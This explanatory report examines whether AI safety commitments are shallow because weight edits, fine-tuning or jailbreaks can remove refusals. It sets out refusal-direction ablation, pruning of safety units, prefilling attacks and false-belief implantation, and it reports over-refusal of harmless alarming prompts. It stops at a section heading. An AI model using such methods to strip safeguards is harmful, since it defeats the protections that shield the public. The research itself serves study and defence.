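# Whether Removability by Weight Editing Shows an AI Commitment Is Shallow

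## Inputs, weights and the question of depth

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a word or part of a word at a time. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. In 2024 a group of researchers reported that a small change to the numbers inside many of these models removes most of the refusals and leaves the models' other abilities largely intact. Some people infer that the commitment behind the refusals was shallow all along, while others accept the finding but reject that inference. Following the disagreement requires a rough understanding of what those numbers are, how training adjusts them to produce refusals, and who can change them.

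### Weights, inputs and activations

Modern language models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple units, or nodes, with connections running from each layer to the next. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones for every user and every conversation.

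The input is everything the model reads before it answers, including the user's question, the earlier conversation, any instructions from the company that runs the service, documents the user has attached, and results from tools such as a search engine. As the input passes through the layers, each node computes a number called its activation. Activations depend on both the input and the weights, so a new input produces a new set of them.

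A single node shows how inputs and weights interact. Suppose it receives the numbers 2 and 1 from the layer before, over connections with weights 1 and −3. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, giving 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1. Real nodes usually do a little more than this. Raising the first incoming number from 2 to 4 would turn the −1 into a 1. So would leaving the incoming numbers alone and raising the first weight from 1 to 2. Later nodes receive the same 1 in both cases, but the first change lasts for one input, while the second alters what the node does with every input from then on.

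Researchers who study a model's internals often refer to a "direction" in its activations. Three activations can be plotted as a point in a room, and a direction is a way that point can move. A real layer has thousands of activations, too many to picture, but the idea is the same. When the model reads a certain kind of text, its activations tend to shift in a characteristic direction.

### How training produces refusals

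Training has two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting base model has picked up a great deal of information and will continue almost any text, including text that begins with a dangerous question. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested three base models, each with eight or nine billion weights, on 420 harmful prompts, many of them disguised, for example as role play. The prompts succeeded 65.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 72.1% on Gemma-2-9B and 33.3% on Qwen3-8B.

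Post-training comes next and produces most of what users recognise as an assistant's manners. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of requests with good answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the model imitates the answers. If some of the examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse as well, and it doesn't need many of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for outputs that people prefer and penalises it for the others. A third, preference optimisation, trains the model directly on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

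Nguyen and colleagues tested their three base models before and after applying several of these methods. For Llama, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 65.5% to 34.3% with plain supervised fine-tuning, to 6.7% when the examples also contained reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and to 1.2% with preference optimisation. The last figure isn't strictly comparable, because preference optimisation needed a somewhat different training set. All three methods also made Llama refuse more of a set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording. The base model refused 6% of these, compared with 59.6% after plain fine-tuning, 42.8% after fine-tuning with reasoning and 34.4% after preference optimisation.

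No one writes a rule such as "refuse requests about weapons" into the program during training. The rule, if it can be called one, is a pattern in the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. That is why it makes sense to ask how the refusals relate to everything else in the weights, and why the answer isn't obvious to the people who trained the model.

### Three ways to change what a model does

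Anyone who can type to a model can change its inputs. Users often do this for ordinary reasons, but some do it to get around refusals, by wrapping a request in a story or rephrasing it until the model complies. People call such inputs jailbreaks. Changing the inputs doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same model.

Fine-tuning changes the weights indirectly. Someone supplies new examples, and the training algorithm computes which weights to change and by how much. Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with safety. A hospital, for example, might want a model that writes better medical notes. But such fine-tuning can still affect refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading access to advanced models, cites a study in which training on either a few adversarial examples or entirely benign data weakened a model's safety training.

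A weight edit changes particular weights directly, without further training. To do this precisely, the editor needs some idea of which internal features produce the behaviour, so the method developed alongside research into how models work internally. Researchers also change a model's activations while it runs, which requires the same kind of access and can have the same effect. The interesting case for the question of depth is the selective edit, which removes one behaviour and leaves the others unchanged.

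Which of these a person can use depends on how the developer has released the model. With access through an application programming interface (API), the model runs on its provider's servers, and users can send inputs and get outputs back but can't reach the weights. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model privately, fine-tune it or edit it. Bengio and colleagues stress that this step is irreversible. Taking a file off a website doesn't remove the copies people have already saved.

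The two overlap more than their definitions suggest. Some providers sell fine-tuning through the API, so customers can change a closed model's weights without seeing them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a case in which researchers removed a closed model's protections this way. Thieves could also take closed weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

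According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of closed models often combine safety training with separate programs that screen for harmful content and with enforcement of the terms of use. A screening program may stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, but it isn't evidence about the model's own dispositions, and a person who runs an open model can leave it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also makes this last point about content filters, and it sets "tamper resistant" open models as a research goal.

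All this matters more because open models aren't very far behind closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the British government's AI institute that the best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

### Commitment, and why refusal stands in for it

In this report, a commitment is a model's stable disposition to keep to a rule or value across situations. If a model refuses to help forge a passport, and still refuses when the user asks in French, when the user claims to be a police officer, and when the forgery is one step in a long and otherwise innocent task, then it has a commitment, at least across those cases. This doesn't imply that the model is conscious or that it cares about forgery.

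Refusal is the usual test case, largely for practical reasons. Refusals are easy to count. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, searched for stock phrases to find refusals of harmless prompts, and had a second model judge whether harmful prompts had succeeded. Developers also add refusal deliberately and fairly late in training, so a base model is often available for comparison. A failure to refuse can also do damage that a lapse of tone can't.

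Still, refusing and having a value are different things. A model can have a value without refusing anything, and it can refuse without expressing a value. Models refuse for many reasons unrelated to harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, studied several: the request is too incomplete to answer, calls for an ability the model lacks, or presupposes that the model has a body, as a question about what it had for breakfast does.

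On the other hand, a value can show in what a model recommends, in the warnings it adds to an answer, or in how it judges a described action. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, suppressed refusal in an open model called OLMo-3 and then tested its moral judgement. Refusals fell from a quarter of the test prompts to none, while the moral judgement score barely changed, at 0.75 without the suppression and 0.73 with it. The result comes from one fairly small model that didn't refuse much to begin with. The test also covered only judgement, and a model may judge a described fraud to be wrong and then help with a real one. But the result shows that counting refusals can miss a good part of what a model has learned about right and wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, is similarly cautious. It argues that where researchers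 have traced refusal to a few components, their findings support the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular but leave open whether safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

### The 2024 finding and the two standards

The question arose from a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and found that refusal depended largely on one direction in the activations. A small edit removed most refusals with little damage to the models' other abilities. They wrote that their findings underscored the "brittleness" of current safety fine-tuning.

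They cautioned that the finding might not hold for larger models, the proprietary models of the time, or later models. They also didn't claim to know what the direction represented, which could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Later work disputes that there is a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes regions of up to five dimensions, and Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. The 2024 paper is therefore best read as the start of a line of research. Its practical finding, that someone with the weights can cheaply remove most refusals from many open models, has held up better than its account of the mechanism.

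"Brittle" describes how easily something breaks, but some later authors moved from it to "shallow", which describes what the thing was like before it broke. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, for instance, describes safety behaviour installed by fine-tuning as "shallow and cheaply reversible when weights are available", as though the two properties went together. Reblitz-Richardson also calls such training shallow "in a measurable way", but immediately adds that the ease of removing refusal doesn't show what the decision to refuse was based on.

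The two sides do not seem to answer each other in any single text, so the standards behind their positions are partly reconstructed from works that draw or resist the inference.

The first standard measures a commitment's depth by its input robustness, which is how well it holds when only the inputs vary, including inputs designed to break it. The model's behavior after someone changes its weights doesn't count for or against the commitment's depth.

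On the second view, a commitment is deep to the extent that it has edit resistance, meaning that it holds when someone changes the weights through editing or fine-tuning. If a small edit removes a model's refusals, then on this view the commitment behind them was shallow, however well it held up in conversation.

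## What it can mean for a commitment to be deep

By both standards, a deep commitment is one that withstands a lot, but they differ on what it should have to withstand. Systems science, which studies how complicated things such as cells and computer networks keep working, defines robustness in a way that allows for this difference.

Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a stated set of perturbations (disturbances). Anyone who uses this definition has to specify the system, the property, what counts as staying the same, and the perturbations. A property can then be robust to some perturbations and fragile to others. They give the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost even though it carried a backup flight computer. A backup is good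 protection against a faulty part, but this fault was in the software, and it crashed the backup moments before it crashed the main computer. We can't say whether the rocket's control system was robust without specifying which faults count. Lesne (2008), who compared the uses of the word in physics, engineering and biology, also argues that its meaning depends on the kind of perturbation.

"Deep" has the same gap. Suppose the system is an open model, the property is its refusal of harmful requests, and we measure invariance by how many of 100 such requests it still refuses. The numbers below are invented.

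| Invented example | Refused, plain requests | Refused, same requests with jailbreaks | Refused, plain requests after a small weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 94 | 14 |
| Model B | 100 | 70 | 90 |

Someone who varies only the inputs will rank A above B, and someone who varies only the weights will do the reverse, even if they agree on every number in the table. Averaging the last two columns doesn't help much, because the average depends on how much each column counts. If weight edits count for a share *s* and jailbreaks for the rest, A scores 94 − 80*s* and B scores 70 + 20*s*. A comes out deeper when *s* is below 0.24, B comes out deeper when it is above, and they tie at 0.24. The right value of *s* depends on what the score is for and, if the purpose is to predict behaviour in use, on who can access the weights, so further tests of either model won't reveal it.

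The size of the perturbations matters as well as their kind. No commitment would survive if an editor overwrote all of a model's weights with those of another model, so edit resistance always means resistance up to some size of change or amount of effort. Resistance to inputs is also limited in this way, and a dozen jailbreaks typed by hand test it less than an automated search through thousands.

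### Five senses of depth

The two sides argue over two senses of "deep", input robustness and edit resistance. Researchers also call something in a model deep or shallow based on at least three other properties: reach, integration, and how far into a reply the safety training acts. None of the five entails any of the others. The imaginary models below show this, because each has one kind of depth and lacks the other four.

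A test of input robustness keeps the request the same and varies what surrounds it, such as the wording, the language, the user's claimed identity or the pressure over a long conversation. A model could pass this test by refusing to help forge a passport whatever anyone types, but still help forge a diploma. A single small edit could remove the passport refusal without harming anything else. The refusal could also depend entirely on the reply's opening words, though users couldn't exploit this if the provider didn't let them write those words.

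To test edit resistance, the tester changes the weights within a stated budget and then repeats the original requests unchanged. Benchmarks of tamper resistance work this way. The imaginary model here refuses one exact sentence about passports, because dozens of separate components each detect that sentence and any one of them can trigger the refusal. An editor has to find them all to remove the refusal. But a user can get the forgery by changing two words of the sentence or by writing the first line of the model's reply. Removing all the components takes nothing else away from the model, since they had no other function.

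Integration is about what else a model loses when it loses the commitment. To test for it, researchers can remove the commitment and then check the model's other abilities, such as arithmetic and reading. Integration is easy to confuse with edit resistance, which is about how much the model must be changed to remove the commitment. For example, a model's refusal to forge passports might depend on a component that the model also needs for any task with several steps, so that one tiny edit destroys both. The refusal would then be integrated but have no edit resistance, and the edit would not be selective. In the same example, a little role play would get around the refusal without any edit.

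A commitment has reach if it holds in cases unlike those in training. A test of reach changes the request itself without disguising it, which distinguishes it from a test of input robustness. For example, a model trained only to refuse to fake passports might also refuse to fake a diploma, a laboratory result or a signature on a will. Its commitment would then have reach even if users could get past all these refusals by claiming to be police officers, and even if a small, clean edit removed the refusals.

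In the remaining sense, a commitment is deep if it still affects what a language model writes well into a reply. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token depends on the ones before it. To test for this kind of depth, a tester writes the start of a harmful reply for the model and checks whether the model stops. Imagine a model that always stops partway through instructions for forging a passport if it recognises them as such, but finishes them if the user says the passport is a stage prop. Its training still acts late in the reply, but the commitment is narrow and easy to overcome by persuasion or remove by editing the weights.

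These cases only need to be possible, and real models are probably less clear-cut. A single cause can make a commitment shallow in several senses at once, and the best-known work on shallow safety training claims to have found such a cause.

### How far into a reply the training acts

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called safety training shallow if it changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of two small models of the time, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Llama's chat version began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable".

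They then took the base models, which had no safety training, and supplied the first words of a refusal for them to continue. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without this opening and 2.1% when its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Refusals are common enough in ordinary text that a base model can already finish one. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing only how replies begin.

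To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible next tokens, where P and Q are the two models' probabilities for each token. It is zero when the models agree. If only two tokens were possible, and the chat model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the base model gave 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be about 1.76. In the real models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

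Qi and colleagues found the same pattern under fine-tuning. Training the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples changed its first few tokens most, and six weight updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. They concluded that input attacks and fine-tuning exploit the same weakness. Their remedies only partly support this. Training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals made the models more robust to some common input attacks, but for fine-tuning they proposed a different remedy, a training objective that limits changes to the opening tokens.

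They gave two fairly mundane reasons for the pattern. People don't normally write training examples that start helping with a crime and then refuse. And in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it never receives a penalty there. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version, in which the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens across updates and the model's predictions for later tokens remain close to the base model's.

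These findings describe the training methods of 2024 more than a permanent feature of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared how strongly a staged training method and standard preference optimisation suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense, but proposes a design in which the model assesses a request before committing to a decision. The effect of training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly, although training had also made the reply itself harder to redirect. A commitment can evidently act later in a reply and still depend heavily on one point.

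Other work complicates the view that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counted the tokens that a base model still favours after safety training, as a sign of what the training had failed to change. Adversarial prompts produced 50% more of these tokens than harmless prompts at the first three positions, and 40% more from position 15 onwards, so the training was incomplete throughout the reply. The most frequent of these tokens were punctuation and formatting rather than anything harmful.

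*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through models' replies and read the activations there. These activations distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply went on, whereas activations at the reply's own words gave a much weaker signal. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer while its activations contain good evidence that the answer is harmful. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that moral judgement survived the suppression of refusal.

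### How deeply a model holds a belief

Research on factual beliefs has tried to measure depth more carefully. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in language models and tested how far the models treated them like claims learned in the usual way. They split depth into three measures. Generality is whether a model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly. Robustness is whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument. The third measure, internal representations, is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

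They compared three ways of implanting a claim, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights:

- Prompting leaves the weights alone. Another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim, and the researchers used whichever worked best.
- Mechanistic editing is a form of weight edit, in this case one that replaces one association with another.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on 40,000 generated texts, such as news articles and textbook pages, set in a world where the claim is true. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't keep bringing the subject up.

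The 24 false claims fell into four classes by plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others concerned events before that date, so the training data contradicted them. "Subtle" claims were technical falsehoods, for example, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" claims conflicted with basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

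To test generality, the researchers might implant the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then ask the model for a program to run a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Prompting and document fine-tuning both passed such tests, except on some egregious claims. Mechanistic editing mostly failed, and could install a particular consequence of a claim without the rest of what the claim implies.

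Fine-tuned beliefs held up better under pressure than prompted ones. The researchers told the models that they had recently learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find the errors in texts that agreed with the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. More time to think made little difference. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B, which is built to reason at length before it answers, changed its mind partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. So prompting gave a belief reach without much input robustness, which means that in real models, too, a belief can be deep in one of these senses without being deep in the other.

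For the third measure, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. Ordinary probes classified most implanted claims as true, whether implanted by prompting or fine-tuning. A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted claims, and trained the probes on both implanted and ordinary statements. These probes identified most of the false claims as false, but missed all the fine-tuned ones about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe may separate two statements for reasons other than disbelief. For example, the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

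Fine-tuning failed most clearly on the egregious claims. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On most of the tests, how plausible a claim was to the model before training accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success. Even the more plausible beliefs weakened considerably when a web search result contradicted them, though debate hadn't had that effect. But a search result supporting the false claim also swayed the original model, which had never had the training. This suggests that the models are heavily influenced by sources that look authoritative, whatever they believed before. So even judged by input robustness alone, the same belief looks deeper when it is tested with an argument than with a document.

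None of the three measures is edit resistance, since Slocum and colleagues changed weights to insert beliefs but didn't measure whether further edits would remove them. Nor did they measure integration, because two statements can have similar activations even if removing one would damage nothing else. One of their side experiments does bear on the size of weight changes. They restricted fine-tuning to rank-one updates, in which the change to each affected block of weights has only one independent pattern. This worked much worse with one pass through the documents, but with ten it again produced strong belief. A change can therefore be small in this sense and still install something that counts as deep on other measures, though the experiment doesn't show how small a change would remove it.

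The study also covers isolated facts, and it lists beliefs about values among the things it leaves out. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* suggests that the difference matters. Models trained on conversations with a liberal or conservative slant carried that slant into a practical task, where it affected gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the models' expressed attitudes to those subjects but not their behaviour on practical tasks. This may only seem to conflict with the smart oven example. A model needs only a baking temperature to program an oven, whereas information about factory farming changes what it recommends for dinner only if the model gives animal suffering some importance.

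A belief may not have a single depth. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs that a tester can check. The model that used the false law of gravity and also rejected it fits that description. Commitments may be similar, in which case a tester should expect the different measures to disagree.

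### Which rule a model has picked up

Examples alone may not show how far a commitment reaches, because the same examples can fit more than one rule. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle this ambiguity by showing them a series of choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. Harm avoidance (a "deep value" in the paper's terms) and formality (a "shallow preference") then explain the choices equally well. To separate the two explanations, the test asks the model to predict whether the user would pick a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally or a fair one that writes formally.

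The test uses eleven values from moral philosophy and psychology and twenty surface preferences, with choices set in eight fields such as healthcare and finance. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the surface preference, so guessing would score about 0.5. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. Giving them forty examples worked no better than giving them five. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. Telling them explicitly to follow the value raised it only to 0.33. Results also varied by value, with predictions following tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%.

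The 0.30 is easy to over-interpret. The examples fit both rules perfectly, so a model that predicts by formality hasn't made a logical error, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting by the value isn't always reasonable. They checked that human participants could recognise the values and preferences in the materials, but people didn't do the prediction task under the same conditions, so there is no human score to compare with the models'. The models, from 2024 and 2025, were also predicting someone else's choices from examples in the input, whereas their own commitments come from training, which may work differently.

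Even so, the same problem arises in safety training. Harmful requests tend to use alarming language, so a model that learns to refuse them could be responding to the harm, the language or both. Plain fine-tuning also made Nguyen and colleagues' Llama model refuse many more harmless prompts with alarming wording, so much of what it had learned was evidently about wording. Such a model could score well on a fixed list of harmful requests and hold up when users rephrase them in equally alarming terms, yet still help with a fraud described in the dull language of an invoice. To measure the reach of its refusals, a tester has to vary harm and wording separately, using harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmful ones that sound routine.

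## The argument that a small, selective edit shows shallowness

Tests of reach don't change the model's weights. People who call a commitment shallow because a weight edit removes it rely on a different kind of evidence, and they have to explain what the edit reveals about the commitment before it was removed. The obvious answer is that it reveals how integrated the commitment was. No one seems to have set out this reasoning in full, so the version below is a reconstruction.

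1. A small edit to the weights removes the model's refusals.
2. The edit leaves the rest of the model unaffected.
3. If an edit can remove something and leave the rest unaffected, that thing was not integrated with the rest.
4. A deep commitment is integrated with the rest of the model.
5. So the commitment behind the refusals was shallow.

The conclusion follows from the premises, at least if a model that has lost its refusals has also lost the commitment behind them. Experiments can test whether the edit is small and whether it leaves the model's other behavior unchanged, but they can't settle the premise that a deep commitment has to be integrated. Someone who judges depth by how well a commitment holds up across inputs will reject that premise. The conclusion would follow just as well without the word "small", although much of the argument's appeal seems to come from it.

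### Who draws the conclusion

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), states the conclusion most plainly. It says that the defences developers build into open models to withstand tampering "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". These defences are meant to survive changes to the weights, so "shallow" may mean only that they didn't. Read that way, the claim is hard to dispute, but it gives someone who judges depth by input robustness no reason to change their mind.

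Li and Kim (2026) come closer to the premises in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. Their hypothesis, which first circulated in 2024, is that safety training teaches a capable but unsafe model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a few stock ways to refuse. Because choosing between two options is simple, they expected that a small part of the model could handle it. They sorted the units (nodes or similarly small components) of two chat models by how much each mattered for safety and for general ability, then removed one group at a time.

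Units that mattered only for safety made up 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing them raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 10% to 66% in the Llama 2 model and from 15.5% to 86.5% in the Llama 3 model. Average scores on six tests of general ability fell much less, from 58.3 to 56.9 and from 61.2 to 57.6 respectively. The effect was specific to those units, since removing the 14.8% of the Llama 2 model's units that seemed redundant raised the success rate of harmful requests only to 14.6%.

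This seems to support the claims that the edit is small and selective, but Li and Kim also describe safety and ability as "deeply intertwined", because about 71% of the Llama 2 model's units fell into a group that contributed to both. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the group was made up of the units left after they removed the clear cases. Their fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence. When they trained the same model on ordinary instructions, its rate of highly harmful answers on one test rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The rate reached only 7.2% when they kept the safety-only units and a few of the shared ones fixed during training, and 4.5% when they kept all the shared ones fixed as well. Safety therefore seems to depend on the shared units too, although keeping more units fixed also leaves less of the model free to change.

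Li and Kim use "superficial" to mean that the training fails to provide a safeguard at every step of a reply, not that the safety units are easy to remove. This is close to what Qi and colleagues meant by "shallow". A writer who cites the 1.3% as proof of shallowness is adding an inference that Li and Kim don't make.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for the premise that a deep commitment is integrated. It describes the values of current models as a coating that developers add once a model has its abilities. It calls for models that "couldn't even function without adhering to their baked-in values", and compares the change to the move from nuclear reactors with separate safety devices to reactors that are safe by design.

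Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the pre-training text so that all of it is presented as the experience of a single "I". For example, the text of *Moby Dick* would come after a statement that "I" am reading *Moby Dick* today. Information about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Simple material would come first and difficult moral dilemmas later. Since the model's skills and knowledge would all be tied to the same "I" as its values, they expect the values to be much harder to separate from the rest.

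The essay reports no experiments. Its evidence that current values are a coating comes from jailbreaks and from fine-tuning that accidentally weakened safety, and it doesn't discuss weight edits like the ones at issue here. Some findings also fit poorly with the idea of a coating. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which base models already refused fairly often, and refusal directions from chat models also worked in base models. Safety training may therefore strengthen something the model already learned in pre-training.

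Integration also has drawbacks. Aydin and colleagues accept that developers would have to choose a model's values before training began, and that the finished model might not adapt easily to products with different goals. Li and Kim propose nearly the opposite, which is to put safety into units that the base model hardly uses, so that it doesn't displace any abilities. They tested this approach with general instruction training on one model with seven billion weights. When they trained only the 20% of units that seemed redundant, the model scored 13.4 on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 8.8 when they trained the whole model. If safety training worked the same way, it would reduce the model's abilities less, but it might also be easier to remove separately.

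The word "deep" also doesn't seem to require that a model be unable to function without its values. A commitment governs how a model uses its abilities, so the abilities might well survive its loss. If a model knows how to forge a passport but is committed to withholding that knowledge, the depth of the commitment gives no reason to expect the knowledge to disappear with it. A more reasonable premise would be that a deep commitment is integrated with the model's other dispositions, such as its caution or its honesty. Tests of reading and arithmetic can't show whether a commitment is integrated in this way.

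### What "small" could mean

An edit can be small because it changes few weights, changes them only slightly, costs little, or takes little knowledge to find. Research on "super weights" suggests that none of these measures depth well.

A super weight is a single weight whose removal severely damages a model. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports one in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. When the researchers set it to zero, the model wrote gibberish and its average score on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. When they instead removed 7,000 other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, the average was still 69.2%. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

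Researchers often measure this kind of damage by perplexity, which *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025), a paper on making models smaller, describes as a measure of how well a model predicts a sequence of words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next. If the model gave each of those words a probability of 1/13, its perplexity would be 13, the same as if it had been guessing among 13 equally likely words.

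Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. For five, they used the published positions that Yu and colleagues had found by looking for extreme activations. For the other five, they picked the largest weights in the relevant part of the model. The table gives some of their results. The last column shows scores on a multiple-choice science test, on which guessing would score about 25%.

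| Model | Weights set to zero | How they chose them | Perplexity, before and after | Science test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Extreme activations | 13.09, 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Extreme activations | 9.59, 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Extreme activations | 9.48, 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Size alone | 9.51, 9.51 | 74.5%, 74.9% |
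| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Size alone | 12.21, 12.21 | 76.8%, 76.8% |

Editing two of OLMo-1B's more than a billion weights raised its perplexity about 3,663-fold. In the five models where weights were chosen by size alone, editing them barely changed perplexity. Subramanian and colleagues take this as a sign that super weights aren't universal. But they didn't search those five models for extreme activations, so the models may have super weights elsewhere.

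Nobody concludes from results like these that a language model's fluency is shallow, even though removing fluency requires editing far fewer weights than removing refusal did in Li and Kim's experiment. Their edit removed roughly 90 million weights if the safety-only units in the Llama 2 model hold a proportionate share of its weights, though removing a smaller group might have had the same effect.

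The number of weights changed is also a poor guide to the effect of the change. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 weights of OLMo-1B, which they had identified as important, and the model's score on the science test fell to 26.3%. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers, the score rose from about 61% to 64%, although they ran this comparison only once.

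The size of an edit is ambiguous when the changes follow a pattern, because a few numbers can control changes to many weights. Subramanian and colleagues cite work by Morris and colleagues (2026) that adapted a model by training only 13 numbers, which controlled coordinated changes across whole layers. Similarly, a single direction describes the edit behind the 2024 finding on refusal, but that edit can alter many weights.

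The size of the change doesn't reliably predict its effect either. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are about 1.20, and setting two of them to zero had no visible effect. Zeroing weights in OLMo-1B made it collapse, although its largest weights are only about 0.83. Llama-7B could lose 7,000 weights almost without harm, including some larger than the one weight it could not lose.

The effort and knowledge needed to make an edit depend on people as well as on the model. Llama-7B already had its super weight when it came out in 2023, and Yu and colleagues later showed how to find such a weight by running a model once on a single prompt. Subramanian and colleagues then ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 samples of text and found the same nine positions standing out every time, in a search that takes minutes on one graphics processor. These discoveries made the models much easier to wreck without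 changing the models themselves. If depth is something a commitment has before anyone edits it, a better search method can't reduce it. How easily a stranger can remove refusals matters a great deal to anyone who has to rely on them, but it is a measure of their dependability rather than their depth.

A defender of the argument can rightly reply that setting a super weight to zero destroys the model's other abilities along with its fluency, so the edit isn't selective, and fluency is deeply integrated by the argument's own standard. But this reply makes the edit's small size irrelevant, so the evidence for shallowness has to come from the premise that the edit leaves the rest of the model unaffected. Someone who simply equates depth with edit resistance can't give this reply. They have to say either that fluency is shallow, which sounds absurd, or that edit resistance measures how easily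 something breaks rather than how deep it is.

### Whether the edits are selective

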